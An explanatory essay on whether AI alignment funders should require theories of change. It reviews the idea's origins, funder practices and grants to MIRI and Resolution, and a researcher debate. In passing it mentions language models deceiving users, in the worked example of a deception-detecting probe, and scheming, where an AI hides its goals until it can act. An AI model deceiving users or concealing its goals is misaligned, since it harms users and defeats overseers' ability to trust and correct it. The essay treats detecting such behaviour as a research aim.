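# Should alignment funders require theories of change for the research they support?

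## What is a theory of change, and what else can a funder require?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes new ways of training a model, tests of how a trained model will behave, and attempts to work out why a model did something it shouldn't have. Philanthropies, governments and AI companies fund it, the companies mostly by giving their own teams staff and computing power. Some funders pool their money. The backers of The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, include the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI and Anthropic. Funders have to choose what to support long before anyone can tell whether the work made AI safer. One option is to ask researchers to explain, step by step, how their work would make AI safer. Such an explanation is called a theory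 of change.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "theory of change" comes from the evaluation of American anti-poverty programmes. In the early 1990s several large foundations were paying for "comprehensive community initiatives", which tried to improve schools, health care, housing and jobs in a poor neighbourhood all at once, and evaluators struggled to tell whether they worked. Carol Weiss sat on the evaluation committee of an Aspen Institute roundtable studying the problem. According to the Wallace Foundation's *Theory of Change Tool for Strategic Planning* (2023), she suspected that these programmes were hard to evaluate because the people running them had never spelled out their assumptions. Her *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) proposed that evaluators write down the "theories of change" behind a programme and then check them one assumption at a time.

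Weiss's example was a job-training course for disadvantaged young people. She found fifteen assumptions in the idea that teaching them skills would get them work. Young people have to hear about the course, sign up and keep coming. The trainers have to teach well, the right jobs have to exist nearby, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay. Any of these can fail, and she thought this was why even the best such courses raised employment by only perhaps 5 to 10 percent. An evaluator who tracks these steps as well as the final employment rate can tell where the course broke down, not just that it did little.

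Weiss wanted to understand programmes that were already funded, not to choose between applicants. She also listed several problems with her idea. One that matters a good deal to funders is that people may state a theory so loosely that no result could count against it, unless they also say what they are *not* assuming.

The Aspen roundtable later turned the idea into a planning method. Anderson's guide for the roundtable, *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, lists four elements: a pathway of outcomes leading to the long-term goal, an indicator for each outcome, the activities meant to produce each outcome, and the assumptions underlying them all. Anderson wants each outcome to be necessary for the goal, and all of them together to be sufficient. Hardly any research project could meet that standard, and not everyone who uses the term applies it. *Theory of Change*, a 2014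 paper on medical interventions, notes that no standard definition exists. A looser definition is enough for a research funder: a stated chain of steps from a piece of work to its intended outcome, with the assumptions behind each step.

Research funders have also adopted the theory of change. *Handreiking economische effecten* (Brouwer, Koopmans and Behrens, 2022), a guide for applicants to the Dutch National Growth Fund, puts it at the centre of every proposal. Some scholars think the borrowing was a mistake. In *Rethinking the language of research impact*, Toomey, Marder and colleagues (2026) write, "Research is not a programme or an intervention." They point out that a school lunch scheme starts from a solution, whereas a study of school lunches starts from a question, and nobody can plan the effects of an answer they don't have yet. That seems right for a lot of science. Some alignment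 research also asks open questions, but some of it tries to build a particular thing for a particular use, and a theory of change suits that kind best.

### A worked example

Suppose two researchers want money to find out whether a language model's internal state looks different when the model is deceiving its user. This is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. On the way to each word, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers plan to train a probe, a small classifier that reads those numbers and estimates whether some property is present, in this case deception. They hope that a developer will one day run the probe on a live system and catch lies that nobody could spot from the text alone. Written out in full, their theory of change might look like this:

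| Link | Assumption | Sign that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Idea to experiment | Deception leaves a trace in the activations, distinct from the topic or from an instruction to lie | The probe tells lies from honest mistakes on examples unlike its training data |
| Experiment to tool | What works on a small model and short questions also works on large models and long, messy conversations | Few missed lies and few false alarms on realistic traffic |
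| Tool to adoption | A developer can run the probe on a live service, and it is better or cheaper than existing checks | At least one developer runs it in a product |
| Adoption to action | Somebody acts on the alarms by blocking the answer, investigating or retraining the model | Alarms lead to recorded changes |
| Action to reduced risk | The lies it catches include ones that would have done serious harm, and models don't come to deceive in ways it misses | Hard to observe; at best, tests in which people try to beat the probe |

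Something close to this has happened at Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot users asking for help with cyberattacks. They were looking for misuse by people rather than deception by the model, but most of the links are the same. Turning the experiment into a tool was difficult because probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar results. They avoided this with new probe designs. One uses the highest-scoring words in a text instead of an average, so that a short harmful passage still stands out in a long document.

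Adoption went better, and Google now runs misuse probes informed by this work in Gemini. A probe adds little computation because it reuses numbers that the model has to compute anyway. When the team passed only the uncertain cases to a language model, the combination did better than the language model alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much. But the link to reduced risk is still weak, because the new techniques did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

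DeepMind's researchers had the company's own production model to work with. An outside team would probably find adoption harder. *Undercurrent*, a system for running probes on live services, was built because of that gap. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes the usual research libraries as handling one experiment at a time, with no provision for response times or failures. Having a tool in place doesn't guarantee action either. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) complains that current interpretability methods "rarely connect understanding to action".

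Writing out the chain also shows how quickly uncertainty compounds. If a funder gives each of the five assumptions a 70 percent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones held, the chance that they all hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent. These inputs are invented, and a 17 percent chance of a large reduction in risk could still be well worth funding. Funding many likely failures in the hope of a few great successes is called hits-based giving. The calculation also covers only the route that was written down. Another team might still learn something useful about how models represent truth from a failed deception probe, so the chance that the project helps in some way is higher than the chance that the whole chain holds.

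### Four separate requirements

The last column of the table holds what Anderson calls indicators. If the funder adds a date to one of them and makes the next payment depend on it, the indicator becomes a milestone, and the researchers now have a quite different sort of grant. Arguments about "requiring a theory of change" often slide from one to the other. There are at least four things a funder might be demanding:

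1. a written theory of change;
2. a theory good enough to win, where the funder picks projects by how convincing their theories are;
3. milestones, meaning results due by a set date on which further money may depend;
4. early success, where the funder stops paying once the first results look bad.

In economics, an abandonment option is the right to stop paying, and failure tolerance is a funder's willingness to continue after poor early results.

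A funder can impose any one of these requirements without the other three. For example, it could ask applicants for a ten-year grant to fill in a table like the one above, then choose among the competent applicants by lottery, set no deadlines and pay for the full ten years whatever happens. This funder would require only a written theory. The theory would still be useful because critics could read it and, ten years later, someone could look up which assumption failed, much as Weiss intended.

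A funder can select projects by theory of change without requiring anyone to write one. Suppose a programme officer talks to the two researchers, works out for herself how a deception probe might matter, and prefers their project to a rival one for that reason. She asks for nothing on paper and pays the whole sum on the first day.

A funder can also require milestones alone. It might pick the pair for their earlier papers and promise the second half of the money when they release 5,000 labelled examples of model deception, due in June, without asking what the examples are for. If they finish in September instead, they get the money then. Another funder might make termination the only condition, giving twenty young researchers a year's salary each, without requiring a plan or setting targets, and then renewing only the ten whose work looks most promising.

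Combining requirements changes their effects. Suppose the two researchers discover in their fourth month that deception leaves no stable trace. If they owe the funder only a written theory of change, they have an interesting result and a reason to revise the theory. But if they also owe a working probe by month twelve, they may be tempted to continue with an approach they no longer believe in. Toomey and colleagues describe how researchers find it hard to leave their original plan once funding milestones depend on it, even when the promised outcomes look unlikely. Selecting projects by their theories of change creates a different temptation, to exaggerate.

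This makes some of the complaints hard to interpret. The STEPS Centre's *Has the ‘impact agenda’ helped agronomy*, written around 2015, suggests that funders' demands had made agricultural research more risk-averse and short-termist and had inflated its claims, though it acknowledges that this is partly speculation. But those funders wanted theories of change, measurable indicators and predicted impacts together. The short-termism seems more likely to have come from targets, and the inflated claims from competition for grants. A funder who asked only for a written theory of change might see little of either.

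### Projects, programmes and portfolios

The scope of a theory of change also matters. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder, uses theories of change at several levels. In *Global Health Research (GHR) Portfolio Theory of Change*, Packington (2026) sets out a chain for NIHR's whole global health portfolio, from well-run studies, through communities and officials who use the findings, to better health in poorer countries. Packington lists the assumptions behind it, including that policymakers are willing and able to act on evidence, and acknowledges that NIHR has less control over each successive step. NIHR also has a "nested" theory for a single programme of research groups, which it expects to produce outputs within five years and long-term impacts after roughly 10 to 25. It encourages applicants to build their own project's theory on the programme's.

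A funder can have a good theory of change for its portfolio without having one for each project. It might reason that nobody understands how deception works inside a model, that thirty cheap exploratory projects will probably turn up two or three good leads, and that it can then pay to develop those. This theory of change is complete, and a critic could dispute its assumptions, but most of the thirty researchers could not honestly write a convincing one for their own work.

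The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction between focused projects, which begin from a theory of change, and exploratory ones. An exploratory project begins from a setting that resembles some aspect of future models and in which progress could plausibly help in several ways. It needs only "at least one somewhat plausible story" for how it would help.

Outsiders can also write a theory of change for a whole line of research. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives one for "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers who work on concrete problems can quickly build monitoring and control tools that help with real safety issues such as hidden goals. A written theory is easier to criticize than one that stays in researchers' heads. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, a post by a critic of the field,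 goes through the stated reasons for doing interpretability one at a time and disputes nearly all of them.

Writing a theory of change for each project multiplies the paperwork. The Communication Initiative describes how scientists and their partners developed theories of change for all 90 projects in one research portfolio. After some online meetings, they held five regional workshops of three to four days, each with about 50 to 60 people. That comes to between 750 and 1,200 person-days, or roughly 8 to 13 per project. The workshops also trained the partners, and writing two pages for an alignment grant application would take far less time, but it would still take some.

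### Which versions of the question have evidence behind them

No study in alignment, and apparently none in any other field, has directly tested whether research goes better when funders demand a written theory of change. The STEPS Centre piece looked for such studies in agriculture, where the demand had been routine for about fifteen years, and found none. Later work on theories of change has tended to address other questions. *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions* (Breuer, Lee and colleagues, 2016) reviews how public health projects develop and use them, but not whether the projects turn out better. *Impact, theory of change, and the horizons of scientific practice* (2021) is a qualitative study that compares the method's assumptions about science with scientists' own views of how their work has effects, and it does not measure results.

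There is more evidence on the other three requirements, though very little of it concerns AI. Economists have studied failure tolerance and long horizons, most famously by comparing biologists on long awards from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar biologists on ordinary government grants. They have also studied milestones, early termination, and whether expert reviewers can predict which projects will succeed. This last question matters for selection because ranking theories of change is of little use if nobody can tell the good ones from the bad. The case for or against asking only for a written theory has to rest on argument, weighing a few days of a researcher's time against the chance of noticing a weak link before the funder spends the money.

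## What do alignment funders ask for now?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest alignment funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

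Much of that isn't research. Alexander Berger reports in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the technical AI safety team made over 200 grants worth $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. Figures for the other funders are less precise, and several are estimates based on public announcements.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | How solid the figures are |
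|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | Over $1B | Its own figures; 2026 is a projection |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60M | About $350M | 2025 from a member of staff; 2026 is an outside estimate from half a year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35M | $20–40M | 2025 is approximate; 2026 is its own plan |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30M | About $100M | 2025 is an estimate; 2026 is its own plan |
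| Schmidt Sciences | About $10M | About $20M | 2025 is the size of one programme; 2026 is an estimate |
| Manifund | About $6M | About $6M | Estimates |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250M | Outside estimate; it plans $1B across all causes |

The rows overlap a little because some funders pass money through others, and they exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The Alignment Project's £27 million is a total for the fund, so it doesn't fit in a table of yearly giving. At the small end, the Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or an average of roughly $42,000 each. It is now closing, and EA Funds, which runs it, has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million.

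### What applicants have to write

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* asked applicants to start with a 300-word expression of interest, and they could expect an answer within two weeks. Applicants did not have to write a theory of change at that stage, mainly because the funder had already written most of one. The request described two dangers: AI agents of roughly human ability that develop goals nobody gave them, and superhuman systems on which today's safety techniques stop working. It listed research that might help with either, and told applicants that "we may ask you to connect your proposal to these motivations".

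The two researchers with the deception probe would have benefited from this, because the list included "activation monitoring" and a sentence on how probes might catch an AI doing something subtly harmful. They would have had to explain how they planned to test their probe, but little about why it would be useful.

Open Philanthropy asked more of applicants with stranger ideas. It marked eight research areas as favourites and set a high bar for three: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. A moonshot proposal also had to be clear about how it would deal with scheming, which is when an AI hides its real goals until it can act on them. The funder acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew. In effect, it had used its own theories of change to select research before anyone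 applied.

The request didn't exclude theoretical work altogether. One of its starred areas was a fairly mathematical problem, estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, an earlier version of the request, acknowledged in a footnote that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques, but added that there might still be enough time for it to matter.

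People who want to start an organisation get a blunter instruction. *Project Tailwind* is Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for founders, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells them early on, "You'll need to articulate a compelling theory of change." Coefficient Giving awards the money in stages, starting with $200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million, then more. A founder whose idea is going well after three months can ask for the next stage immediately, while one whose idea is going badly can presumably finish the first grant but has no promise of a second. So Tailwind selects founders by their theory of change and then rewards early success fairly strongly.

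The Alignment Project, a UK-led fund, went furthest in working with applicants on their theories of change. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and the team's ability to deliver. Under actionability, AISI looks for "pathways for impact", including how the findings will reach people who can apply them. This is the part of a theory of change that runs from results to adoption. In the first round, applicants wrote up to 500 words on the problem and up to another 500 on what they would deliver and when. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks with a "research sponsor",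 and AISI's staff helped them sharpen their theory of change, plan and budget. A panel that excluded the sponsors judged the finished proposals.

The coaching seems sensible for a fund that wants researchers from outside the field. Its grantees include Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and information shape behaviour, and who can't be expected to know how an AI developer might use their results. Another grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They will check whether that predictability lets anyone steer a model towards safer outcomes, which tests a link in the project's own theory of change. However, most applicants were rejected before anyone offered to help with their theories, and when applicants are coached, the panel can't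 easily tell how much of a polished theory is their own.

The Alignment Project also has milestones. AISI pays monthly in arrears, "subject to submission of milestone-based reporting", and at the end it checks whether the project met all the agreed outcomes. Read literally, the monthly condition only requires researchers to send a report, so they might still be paid if they report that a milestone has slipped. A lot depends on how strictly AISI's staff apply the condition.

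The Long-Term Future Fund's approach was looser, judging by a related fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). ARM Fund's managers write in *Our grantmaking process* that they are "most excited" by applicants with a clear theory of change, but will fund a good enough project "even if the case for impact is more vague". A vague theory of change lowers an application's score but doesn't rule it out. One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, other managers can add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold of between 2.5 and 3.

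The managers will also make grants to learn something. The same team was the first to fund Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted that such videos were worth paying for. The team made the grant partly to find out whether they were, and now counts it among its better ones.

The new Transformative AI Fund describes its money as "tolerant of failure". By this, EA Funds means hits-based giving, in which it expects most of its grants to achieve little. A fund can tolerate failures across its portfolio and still drop any researcher who has a bad first year.

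### Regrantors, temporary evaluators and a shortage of staff

Some researchers get funding with much less paperwork through regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to a chosen person, who makes grants on their own judgement. Manifund runs a public platform for this, where a grant can go through in days. Its 234 grants in 2025 averaged about $26,000. A regrantor may well have a theory of change in mind, but nobody has to write it down.

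The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, brings in temporary evaluators. One of them, commenting on a 2026 hiring appeal from Coefficient Giving, said that evaluators spend a month or two looking into applicants and then direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Coefficient Giving replied that this only works for proposals that happen to arrive. Its own staff increasingly do "active grantmaking", in which they decide what the field is missing, outline an organisation that would supply it, and look for a founder.

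In active grantmaking, researchers carry out work based on the funder's theory of change rather than their own. In his letter, Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, warns against the "strategic funder" trap of treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". He adds that his organisation has no "single theory of change" for making AI go well.

Active grantmaking also takes far more staff time per dollar, and funders are short of staff. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It says that when it can't fill a post, that money usually goes unspent for another year. It had already closed one request for proposals so that staff could work on active grantmaking.

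The temporary evaluator found this hard to believe, since he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He was told that some groups want to diversify their donors, some could do useful work with more money but not enough to justify a grant, and some are waiting in a queue that nobody has time to clear. The first two explanations are about judgement, but the queue is a staffing problem, and it matters most when deciding whether to require theories of change. A longer application form gives overworked staff more to read, although a good two-page theory of change might save a grantmaker an afternoon of working it out alone.

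Coefficient Giving has so far responded by cutting steps from its grant approvals. A typical grant now needs active approval from just one person besides the grant investigator. It recently approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation.

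### Hits-based giving

A decade earlier, in a 2016 essay on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy had explained why it funds long shots. It asked readers to compare two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths, and the other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise does nothing. Both prevent the same number of deaths in expectation (0.1 × 5,000 = 500), so a funder trying to do the most good on average shouldn't prefer the safe grant. If the long shot could prevent 6,000 deaths, it would be the better choice, even though it would still fail 90 percent of the time. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail.

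The essay's examples are major successes. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Open Philanthropy picked these examples with hindsight and conceded that survivorship bias was possible.

A more relevant case in Berger's letter is the $250,000 the funder gave in 2019 to a student side project, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project grew into MATS, which had five fellows in its first cohort and now trains around 100 people at a time. MATS reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This example was also chosen after it had succeeded. A training programme's results are unusually easy to measure, whereas there may never be a comparable figure for the effect of a theorem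 about how neural networks learn.

If the best grants look bad beforehand, a funder has to drop some normal requirements. Open Philanthropy decided not to require strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of experts. It also didn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing. It worried that staff would picture the public write-up while considering a grant and "shy away if it seems like too tall an order". They would then favour grants that were easy to justify on a page over those whose case rested on years of scattered conversations. To avoid this, staff argued for grants in internal documents, and other people wrote the public version after decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

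The same thing could easily happen to applicants. A researcher who has to persuade a panel in 500 words may choose the project with the simplest story over the one she thinks is best. This seems a good reason to be wary of ranking applicants by their theories of change, but it's a much weaker objection to asking for one at all. Open Philanthropy kept its internal write-ups, and it still wanted to consider how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals. Nobody can judge that without some idea of how the project leads to the goals. Hits-based giving drops the demand that the story be *likely*, so the deception probe's invented 17 percent chance would not have ruled it out.

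### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Open Philanthropy soon had to apply these ideas to a hard case, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a nonprofit founded in 2000, was one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment. Its main research programme, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical. One problem it studied was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. MIRI hoped that an AI built on well-understood principles of reasoning would be more reliable.

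In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research programme in unusual depth. MIRI chose five recent results for the review. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (later the chief executive of Anthropic), divided the reviews of four of these results among themselves. Eight outside academics, seven of them professors, reviewed the same work. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and why it might matter, and then everyone involved in the decision met for a day.

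Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its Agent Foundations research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The reviewers judged the combined output to be about what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years.

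MIRI had predicted much of this. It told Open Philanthropy beforehand that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research was any good. If that was right, a bad review was only weak evidence against the research. Open Philanthropy had no better test available and described its verdict on the agenda's potential as tentative. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic of the advisers.

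The funder decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. It said it still funded MIRI because it might be wrong about the research and because MIRI brought thoughtful people and unusual views into a tiny field, had described the alignment problem early and in detail, and had put a lot of staff time into the review. None of these reasons required Agent Foundations to have a convincing theory of change, and the published account included no research target for the $500,000.

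Open Philanthropy thought it would probably renew MIRI's funding after one year. To renew it after two years, it would likely want "a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the relevance of the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning work, or some other new benefit. A better theory of change was therefore one of several ways MIRI could qualify.

MIRI didn't have to wait that long. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was not far below the annual amount Open Philanthropy had earlier refused to give. The main reason was that an outstanding machine learning researcher who also cared about AI safety had written a very positive review of one MIRI result, "logical induction". Open Philanthropy was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had made more grants in the field by then. Its advisers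 were still sceptical on balance, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This was an example of hits-based giving, because one expert's enthusiasm counted for more than the average opinion.

The grants continued to grow. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $2.65 million over two years. It set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee, and its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little. MIRI (2020) announced a further $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant up to then. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020), the committee again set the amount, and the funder's view of the pros and cons had still not changed much. The four grants total about $14.6 million.

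MIRI itself later moved away from this work. MIRI (2025) says that technical research was its main focus until about 2022, after which it turned to warning the public about superintelligent AI. In the comments on a 2024 newsletter from MIRI (2024), a staff member explained that the leadership no longer had enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good that the work existed. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), but by then MIRI had a very different theory of change.

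The 2016 reviewers seem to have been right about timing, since deep learning advanced rapidly within the period they had in mind. But a research group losing hope in an agenda doesn't prove that the agenda was worthless, and some of the agenda's ideas have since appeared in the plans of a much richer organisation.

### Resolution

Resolution is a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders come from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads it. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving in the week of 10 July. This is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant and 320 times what MIRI got in 2016.

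Resolution published a theory of change in its launch announcement. It argued that AI companies mostly find problems by testing and then fix them, so they have little reason to be confident that a superintelligent system will behave safely before they train it. Resolution wants to provide such reasons by developing a better science of deep learning and proving that certain training methods make unsafe behaviour very unlikely. It will pursue several lines of research at once, "all of which could fail", with AI systems doing a growing share of the work. Its interests include agent foundations.

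The founders acknowledge that their proofs will rest on assumptions that may not hold for real neural networks. They also write that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale, so adoption is a serious problem here, as it was for the deception probe. If Resolution finds only obstacles, it intends to publicise them as evidence that alignment is hard. This part of the plan is more robust, because that evidence might be useful whether or not any method works.

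Resolution says it took six weeks to go from first conversation to confirmed grant. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base grant, which includes a small budget for regranting to other researchers. The other $52 million is conditional on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, so these conditions mostly test whether it can use the money. The terms it announced don't require a theorem by a certain date, a technique that works, or an AI company willing to adopt one, so Resolution could meet them without proving anything of value.

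Open Philanthropy did nearly the opposite with MIRI in 2016, when it spent months' worth of expert time scrutinising the research and then withheld most of the money. Part of the difference is probably that Irving helped to develop the main technique that companies now use to align language models, whereas the 2016 reviewers worried about MIRI's lack of hands-on experience with machine learning. Part of it is haste, since Coefficient Giving now thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Research results will presumably matter more next time, because Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several funders once it has, in its own words, demonstrated success.

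## Why do alignment researchers disagree about requiring one?

Alignment researchers mostly argue about this in comment threads. The fullest exchange took place on LessWrong, a forum where many of them post, after Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and now chose problems by how much solving them would help advanced AI go well. Nanda made the same case the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

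### The exchange

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied that he distrusted this whole way of reasoning. He thinks open-ended curiosity drives much of the best science, and that people who keep asking about theories of change, or about what will produce results within ten years, drift away from that curiosity. For the most important breakthroughs, he wrote, "it's nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for them in advance." He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented their theories.

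Ngo claims that nobody can foresee what a great discovery will be good for, and that trying to foresee it makes researchers choose worse problems. But Ngo was writing about how researchers choose their own work, not about grant applications. A researcher could write two pages for a funder in an afternoon and then go back to following her curiosity, as long as her funding didn't depend on what she wrote.

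Ngo also complained that much of the field had become "marginalist". His examples included tests of dangerous abilities, forecasting, scary demonstrations and bills such as California's SB 1047. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, wrote the main reply. Shah thinks the vast majority of progress in the world comes from marginalist approaches, so anyone who believes they can succeed that way should lean towards it. Nanda agreed. He doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but he thinks incremental work can reduce the risk a lot. He thinks a search for a grand new paradigm might do even better or might waste a great deal of time. Shah wasn't a neutral party, since the post thanks him for being right about many of its points well before the people who wrote it were.

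Shah also argued that existing lines of work, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure of it beforehand. Ngo replied by withdrawing the word "marginalist" because it mixed up two complaints. One was that some people had stopped trying to make models more aligned and were gathering evidence to persuade politicians. The other was that people who were still trying worked as engineers rather than scientists. He wanted more science, by which he meant work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether their solution worked. Shah stood by his claim, now applying it to engineering, but noted that he and Ngo were using "engineering" to cover a lot of what most people would call science.

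Ngo's preference is itself a rough theory of change, in which understanding intelligence lets researchers tell whether a system is safe before they build it. Resolution won $160 million with a similar theory. So Ngo seems to object more to theories of change for single projects than to one for a whole field.

### How hard is alignment?

Shah thought the real disagreement was about whether incremental work helps at all, and he used a logistic curve to explain why he expected it to. Let *p* be the chance that AI goes well and *x* a measure of everything that makes it safer, with

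p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The slope of this curve is *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 50 percent, raising *x* by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points. If *p* is 2 percent, the same improvement adds only about 0.2 points. Someone who thinks incremental work is nearly useless should therefore usually think humanity is close to the bottom of the curve. Ngo, however, puts the chance of catastrophe below half, and he accepts that few people share his combination of views.

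Ngo's position is still consistent, because the curve only helps if people can tell which way they are pushing *x*. He is unsure whether much of the field's work is good or bad, including RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a chatbot with people's ratings). He considers only agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability robustly good. Shah accepts that any part of the field could make things worse, but expects the total effect to be clearly positive.

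Researchers' opinions on how hard alignment is have also diverged. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment makes no further progress. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Extra work of any kind adds less near the top of Shah's curve, where the slope at a 6.5 percent risk is about a quarter of the slope at 45 percent. A funder with Dalrymple's estimate might reasonably ask applicants which remaining danger they expect to reduce. A funder who shares Ngo's doubts would worry that the answers all describe the wrong kind of work.

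Nanda's team conceded part of Ngo's point in advance. They wrote that basic science might well produce the biggest insights, and that some of the field should pursue it. But they expect researchers to do too much of it anyway because it's enjoyable, so they think the next researcher should probably be more pragmatic. Ngo thinks the field already does too little basic science. They disagree partly because the team was writing about interpretability, while Ngo meant AI safety as a whole.

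### Can curiosity make AI more dangerous?

Wei Dai, who published one of the first designs for a cryptocurrency in 1998 and argued for pausing AI development as early as 2004, agreed that curiosity drives science, but this worried him. Curiosity had also driven most of the progress in AI, at least until money and power became the main motives, and so had helped to create the danger. He would hesitate to encourage more curiosity, even among safety researchers.

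His worry rests on a distinction in Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* between problems that company leaders and governments can understand and problems that they can't. Leaders probably won't release an AI while a problem they understand remains open, but they may well release one despite a problem they don't understand. A researcher with good intentions might therefore do excellent work on a problem leaders understand and, by solving it, remove the only thing that was delaying a dangerous release.

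Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that with deep learning the field paused this effort to pursue better scores on measurable tasks. On this account, AI became dangerous because researchers weren't curious enough. He admitted that it's easy to fit such a story to the past, and suggested checking whether critics of deep learning had complained that it gave no insight into cognition. He suspected they had, but he hadn't looked. Even if they had, this wouldn't show that a more curious field would have built safer machines.

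There is a more direct reason to think that alignment research can speed up capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that the reasoning needed to turn the mess inside an AI into something people can aim would also help them make it more capable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, gives some examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus found a way to trace what an image classifier was responding to, and used it to find a classifier that beat the others of its day. Later, the discovery of "induction heads", which help a language model continue a pattern it has already seen, led to better versions of a rival model design. The essay presents these as achievements to answer people who think interpretability has contributed little to AI. The examples show that interpretability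 research has improved capabilities, but not how much it sped up their development.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) quotes Ngo's list of the field's mistakes, which includes alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, especially building automated alignment researchers. So Ngo shares some of Dai's worry, but not his remedy.

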